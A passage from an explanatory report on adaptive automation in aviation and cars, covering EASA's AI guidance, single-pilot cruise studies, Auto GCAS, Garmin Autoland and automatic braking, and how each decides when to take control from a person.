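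Most adaptive automation that relies on AI would belong to EASA's Level 2. EASA's guidance for this level (March 2024) separates cooperation, in which the user keeps full authority, from collaboration, in which the user has only partial authority. AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation Updated Concept Paper* (2024) gives the agency's example of collaboration, a virtual co-pilot that detects the pilot's workload and condition and may intervene.

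That guidance covers machine learning, so it would apply to a classifier trained on brain signals but not to a rule that counts unanswered messages. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed next version that adds other kinds of AI, including systems that reason with symbols and rules, and covers Level 3 for the first time. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026.

EASA's conference paper doesn't treat a human "in the loop" as sufficient protection. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, how override and training work, whether the test evidence covers unusual conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance declines after the system enters service. These questions cover much of what a safety case would need, but they set no workload limit, so the applicant still has to propose and defend one.

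Binding requirements will take longer. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

### One pilot at the controls

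Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement known as extended minimum-crew operations. EASA commissioned a study of whether it could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Minimum-crew certification uses a similar comparison with an accepted reference, but here the reference has a second pilot at the controls.

The concept allows one pilot to fly alone as long as the autopilot is working and no serious problem has appeared. That pilot wakes the other if the workload becomes too high. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined these conditions event by event. Some triggers are clear, such as an engine failure, which always ends the period alone. But for six kinds of event, including hazardous weather and calls from the cabin, they concluded that detailed criteria for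 waking the other pilot "cannot be given", because the right moment depends on the flight and on the pilot's physical and mental state.

The pilot therefore has to judge their own workload early. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the returning pilot also needs a briefing. A pilot who waits until they are overloaded may have to cope alone for much of that time while also explaining the situation. In the simulator, pilots who foresaw the demands of a medical emergency and called the other pilot back early had a lower workload than those who waited. The pilots chose when to act, so the difference may partly reflect their skill.

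The simulator tests found more evidence of boredom and fatigue than of overload. Pilots rated their workload during the cruise as comfortable or lower, but 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Workload could become high during a complex system failure, though it varied greatly between crews. One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Crews responded to an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, but by then the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit. The tests involved few crews, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

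A monitoring system would also have to replace the colleague who notices that a pilot is unwell. A colleague can notice pale skin or an illogical action and then ask a question. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues use that average as the benchmark for a machine and conclude that current equipment is less accurate than a co-pilot.

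*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of using sensors to monitor pilots. Talking and moving disturb heart readings, while sunglasses and changing light interfere with eye tracking. A system set to avoid false warnings may not warn until a pilot has been asleep for minutes. Monitoring how pilots use the controls avoids bodily sensors, but pilots may have little reason to touch the controls during cruise. Researchers who tested such a monitor on 28 flights for Airbus found that pilots' inputs alone weren't enough to detect fatigue reliably. European privacy law and pilots' objections may also rule out medical monitoring.

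False alarms would be a problem because sudden, complete incapacitation is rare. For pilots aged 55 to 64, the report's upper estimate is about one case per million hours. Euro NCAP suggests a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours for unresponsive drivers. At that rate, a cockpit monitor would wake the resting pilot about 960 times for each real case. Fatigue is far more common. In a survey for the study, 39 percent of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment mentioned fatigue. But fatigue develops gradually, so it is harder to say when a pilot has become unfit to fly alone.

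*Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a journal article that a pilots' union reprinted, describes incapacitation sensors as unavailable or not reliable enough. The union's members have an interest in keeping two pilots at the controls, but EASA's contractors reached much the same view.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as today's two-pilot flights. This is a weaker conclusion than saying it is dangerous. The study couldn't assess how much several systems still in development would help, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them.

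EASA has since focused its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. Systems that relieve workload or monitor alertness will have to be shown to help on these flights before EASA considers leaving one pilot alone at the controls. With two pilots aboard, the second can check whether an alert is right, and if the monitor misses a pilot who isn't alert, the other can still fly the aircraft. So airlines could measure how often the monitors err before anyone's safety depends on them.

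## What systems in service use as their conditions for taking over

Some automation already takes control of aircraft and cars on its own. Fighter aircraft pull up to avoid hitting the ground, small aircraft land themselves when the pilot can't, and cars brake for obstacles. The designers of these systems had to specify when a machine may act in place of a person, and none did so by measuring workload or stress.

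### The fighter aircraft system that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter just before it would hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a case in which the system began its recovery at around 8,700 feet, with the pilot unconscious and the F-16 flying at about 650 knots.

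Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the system's three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version, explains why avoiding collisions, the system's purpose, comes last. The system switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's orientation, because a recovery based on wrong data could steer the aircraft into the ground. It also stays inactive unless a collision is imminent, because pilots turn off systems that keep interfering. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) noted that pilots quickly learned to tune out or switch off the warnings from earlier systems.

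Mark Skoog, who managed the project for NASA, described the calculation in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009). The computer repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g), and a climb.
2. It scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a side view of the ground.
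3. It allows for errors in the predicted path and the map.
4. It compares the two and starts the recovery at the last moment.

According to Air Force Reserve Command, the automation takes over when the aircraft's predicted path touches the terrain profile. This trigger is geometric, so an engineer can reproduce it from recorded data.

The harder the pull-up, the later the recovery can start. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. If it follows a circular arc, it loses roughly 210 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up but 850 metres in a 2 g one. The gentler recovery would have to start about five seconds earlier, when many pilots would still be flying the dive on purpose. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that researchers agree, for this reason, that an acceptable intervention has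 to be "timely and aggressive".

### A limit taken from what pilots do

Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance activation by height above the ground. The Auto GCAS team instead used "available reaction time", which is how much longer the system could delay the recovery and still have the aircraft clear the terrain. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 600 knots loses about 230 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 10 degrees and 300 knots loses about 40 metres. A fixed height limit would trigger the recovery too late in the steep dive or needlessly early in the shallow one.

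To find out how late the automation should take over, the team had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time from when pilots would no longer call a recovery a nuisance to the last moment when a maximum-performance recovery would clear the ground, and the automation has to act within it.

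Suppose pilots in a given dive all pull up with at least 1.5 seconds to spare. A system that waits until one second is left will never act before a pilot who is flying normally. If it does act, the pilot has already waited longer than pilots normally do. The remaining time is therefore evidence about the pilot as well as the aircraft, and the system can measure it without a sensor on the pilot's body.

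Auto GCAS can act without diagnosing what is wrong with the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists loss of consciousness, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and task saturation among the causes of the crashes that the system is designed to prevent. Task saturation is a form of overload, so Auto GCAS protects overloaded pilots, but only in the last seconds before impact. It doesn't reduce their workload before then.

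Pilots were as reluctant to be overridden by Auto GCAS as they had been in the Cognitive Cockpit project. The testers at first let them override the recovery at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes Skoog as saying that even a slight input in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. This and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed the team's view of pilot override. Pilots can still turn Auto GCAS off during operations. Two arrows on their display also come together as a recovery approaches, so an alert pilot can act first.

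### Unwanted activations and saved pilots

Flight testers began with recoveries that had at least four seconds to spare and reduced the margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping if the crew became uncomfortable. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights in this phase, with more than 141 flight hours and 1,600 automatic recoveries. On the last flight, the pilot flew low enough to kick up desert dust without an unwanted activation. The report doesn't give a rate of unwanted activations for the other flights. Crews deliberately provoked most of the 1,600 recoveries, so these are evidence that the system protects the aircraft.

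Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its proven reliability and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training. However, test pilots who had worked on the system are not typical users, and the researchers warned that squadron pilots might come to trust it too much and fly more aggressively.

An undated count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. As a rough check, the US military lost 17 F-16s between 2000 and 2013 in crashes the system could have prevented, or about 1.2 a year. At that rate, about ten more would have crashed in the following eight years, but the FAA VAIL Project reports none in more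 than eight years since the system's installation. The expected number of crashes is close to the number of claimed saves, although the fleet's size and missions changed in the meantime.

The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes, but that figure is a design aim based on past accidents, not a success rate measured in service. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system on the F-16, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

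The same approach works less well in small civilian aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version tuned for these aircraft. It prevented 98.5 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when the researchers replayed more than 8,000 real flights, the system would have intervened unnecessarily on over 30 percent of them. Most of these interventions were near airports, where pilots descend to land, and some came during practice for emergency landings. The replayed flights totalled about 3,000 hours, so a pilot could expect an unneeded takeover in less than two hours of flying, often enough that few pilots would have left the system on.

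A planned airliner version would have given the crew time to respond first. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes an engineer, Bateman, who said the system would wait a long time after the "pull up" alarm, and then at least another six to nine seconds, before it acted. The crew would thus have ignored several alarms before the system took control of the aircraft.

### Emergency landings in small aircraft

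Garmin's Autoland, first certified in 2020, chooses an airport, flies there, talks to air traffic control and lands. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It can also start by itself, although the details vary between aircraft:

- **Loss of cabin pressure:** the air in the cabin becomes dangerously thin, and the autopilot descends. Autoland follows if the pilot doesn't intervene.
- **No interaction:** the pilot hasn't touched the controls or displays for a long time and doesn't respond to prompts.
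- **Loss of control:** the aircraft's stability protection has had to correct its flight repeatedly or for a long time, and the pilot still doesn't respond.

Cabin pressure is a good proxy because its effect on people is well known. At 25,000 feet, someone without extra oxygen can typically act sensibly for only three to five minutes. A workload threshold has no comparable physiological basis.

Autoland's first emergency use came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air 200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost pressure over Colorado. Bulgarian National Television's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет* cites Chris Townsley, head of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that Autoland started automatically after the pressure loss, and that the pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave it on. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan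 Airport near Denver. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* adds that air traffic control had been unable to reach the pilots, and that the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned.

Autoland sent air traffic control an automatic message that the crew was incapacitated. Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса* reports that this caused confusion, because the aircraft's operator said both pilots had been conscious throughout. Autoland was right to activate when the cabin lost pressure, but its message about the pilots was wrong. The error did little harm because the pilots could have taken back control, but it shows that a physical condition can justify activation without establishing that the crew is incapacitated. The FAA opened an investigation.

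Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026 and that landing was still the only recorded real-world activation. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, counts more than 15 aircraft models. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so certification tests remain the main evidence that Autoland works. The small number of activations is unsurprising, because if 2,500 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year and pilots became incapacitated once in a million hours, the fleet would average one case every two years.

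### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking acts far more often, which makes its benefits easier to measure. Its main input is the time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a stationary vehicle and approaching at 15 metres per second. The driver has two seconds and could stop by braking at 3.75 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. One second later, stopping would require 7.5 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. A driver who has done nothing by then has probably not noticed the danger. Many systems also hold off braking if the driver steers or accelerates hard, because they treat either action as a response.

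In crash records, automatic braking prevents more accidents than warnings, which is consistent with Inagaki and Sheridan's equations. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found in 2017 that warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27 percent, and warnings combined with automatic braking reduced them by 50 percent. In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which is run by US carmakers and the government, reported that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49 percent. The reduction was 46 percent for 2015–2017 models and 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. For frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, it was only 9 percent.

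These studies compare cars with and without the system, so differences between their drivers could explain part of the result. But the studies cover many ordinary drivers, which no trial of workload-triggered automation has done.

False braking is the main harm. Mazda recalled about 35,000 cars in 2019 because faulty programming could make them brake for obstacles that weren't there. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 in 2021 after a software update that could cause false collision warnings or sudden braking. Recalls reveal defects that manufacturers can trace, but not how often cars that work as designed brake falsely.

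The US rule on automatic braking, as adopted in 2024, includes two tests for false activation. The car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without adding more than 0.25 g of braking. Two tests are too few to establish a false activation rate, but the rules for detecting drowsy or unresponsive drivers contain no comparable test. Regulators can write one for braking because everyone agrees that a steel plate is not an obstacle, but they would struggle to find a person who is just as clearly not overloaded.

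### Counterexamples in service

The three systems suggest that automation in service takes over based on how much time remains and whether the person has responded, without inferring the person's mental state. Trains have worked this way for decades. Many have a vigilance device that stops the train if the driver doesn't press a button or pedal in time.

Some systems in service do use the person's state. In 2006, Lexus introduced a camera that checked whether the driver was facing forward. If the driver was looking away and an obstacle lay ahead, the car warned earlier. Cars that stop for an unresponsive driver also monitor the driver's eyes. Both systems rely on visible behaviour and have little need to guess what the driver is thinking.

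The clearest example in service of adaptive automation triggered by an estimate of workload is a system that Volvo put in cars it sold to the public in the early 2000s. It used steering, braking and other vehicle data to estimate whether the driver was busy, and held back phone calls and less important messages until the demand fell.

| System | What it responds to | Strongest action |
|---|---|---|
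| Auto GCAS | Predicted path and terrain | Flies the aircraft |
| Autoland | Lost pressure, loss of control or no response | Lands the aircraft |
| Automatic braking | Time to collision and the driver's inputs | Brakes |
| Train vigilance device | A missed button or pedal press | Stops the train |
| Car drowsiness warning | Steering and lane position | Warns |
| Volvo's workload manager | Steering, braking and other vehicle data | Delays calls and messages |

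Manufacturers do sell systems that infer workload or drowsiness, but they give them little authority. Delaying a phone call needlessly does almost no harm, so a crude estimate is good enough, as it was for listing flights in the earlier example.

In 2002, Taylor and colleagues reported that several parts of the Cognitive Cockpit's "safety net" were already in operational use, including ground-proximity warning and collision avoidance. The safety net still lacked a sufficiently reliable way to detect a pilot's failing performance. Their own monitor combined brain activity, heart signals, eye movements, control inputs and the pilot's ratings with data from the aircraft, and it remained a research system.

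A measured mental state could still justify a takeover. The deployed systems deal with collisions and incapacity, where the harm is physical and the deadline can be calculated. When an air traffic controller is overloaded, there may be no deadline to calculate until two aircraft are already converging, and by then the most useful time to help has passed.

### The cliff-edge argument

In *To automate or not to automate*, Mark Young and Neville Stanton (2023) of the University of Southampton argue against any sharing of a task between person and machine. In their view, a person should control the task until automation can do all of it with perfect reliability, and designers should then go straight to full automation. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle because it allows no stages of partial automation in between.

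One argument against partial automation is that the people kept as a fallback lose attention and skill through disuse. The more reliable the automation, the more they depend on it and the less prepared they are when it fails. It also tends to fail in the hardest situations, when they most need help. On this view, partial automation becomes more dangerous as it approaches perfection, and an adaptive system that returns a task when workload drops only adds handovers.

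Young and Stanton cite models in which introducing automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They caution that the models may leave out the harm automation does to human performance, and that the sensors used for automation can help in the meantime by informing the driver. For example, a car could display the closing speed to the vehicle ahead and leave the driver to control the distance.

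Lyons and colleagues write that warnings did not solve the problem of fighters flying into the ground partly because pilots can't always use them. An unconscious pilot can't respond, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, concluded that any further large drop in accidents would require systems that take control.

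Auto GCAS is hard to place under the cliff-edge principle. During a recovery, the system does the whole task and nobody has to supervise it or be ready to step in, so it doesn't depend on a pilot who may not be paying attention. But it is not perfectly reliable, and it does nothing when its data are doubtful. If the Air Force had waited for a perfect system, it would have gone without the saves Auto GCAS has made. Young and Stanton accept automation of sub-tasks that need little conscious thought or exceed human limits, such as stability control in cars. An emergency pull-up could qualify when the pilot is unconscious, though a conscious pilot can perform the same manoeuvre.

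Taylor and colleagues argue for graded help with disorientation. Better information would prevent disorientation in pilots who wouldn't recognize it. Pilots who recognize it and can still recover could fly on instruments or let the aircraft fly itself, and the computer would take over for pilots who recognize it but can't recover. Graded help can begin minutes before a collision, while a system that only takes over at the last second gives the pilot no earlier support. The weakness of graded help is that the computer has to tell these three groups apart.

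The cliff-edge argument is strongest against automation that does most of a task for hours, because people have time to become dependent on it. It is weaker against a takeover that a pilot may never experience. CODA and the adaptive systems in the simulator trials fall between these cases because they change the division of work several times in a shift. Nobody has yet recorded enough ordinary shifts under such a system to show whether controllers lose skills or stop checking.

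### The takeovers that never came

Field records count interventions, so they are most useful for studying the occasions when a system acted. Their usefulness for studying failures to act depends on whether those failures leave evidence.

If Auto GCAS fails to act when it should, the aircraft usually crashes, and investigators can work out whether the system was on and what it calculated. If automatic braking fails to act, the car may also crash, but a police report rarely shows whether the sensors detected the obstacle. Near misses leave no record in either case. Missed cases are even harder to count for emergency landing systems. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) describes a 2024 flight in which a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A after the pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest. A list of automatic landings would omit that flight, although Autoland is designed for this kind of emergency.

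Missed overload is the least visible error. If a workload-triggered assistant stayed off, its log would look the same whether the controller was coping well or dropping minor tasks to keep aircraft apart. Even the count of unanswered messages in the earlier example would look normal if a struggling controller had cleared messages without reading them.

Replaying recordings through the software can recover some of this information. The 98 percent aim for Auto GCAS comes from past accidents, and Hook and colleagues used ordinary flights to count unneeded activations. For overload, researchers would also have to judge independently whether the controller needed help and review periods in which the system did nothing. If the system missed one case of overload in every 200 hours, they would need to examine about 600 randomly chosen hours to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed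 case.
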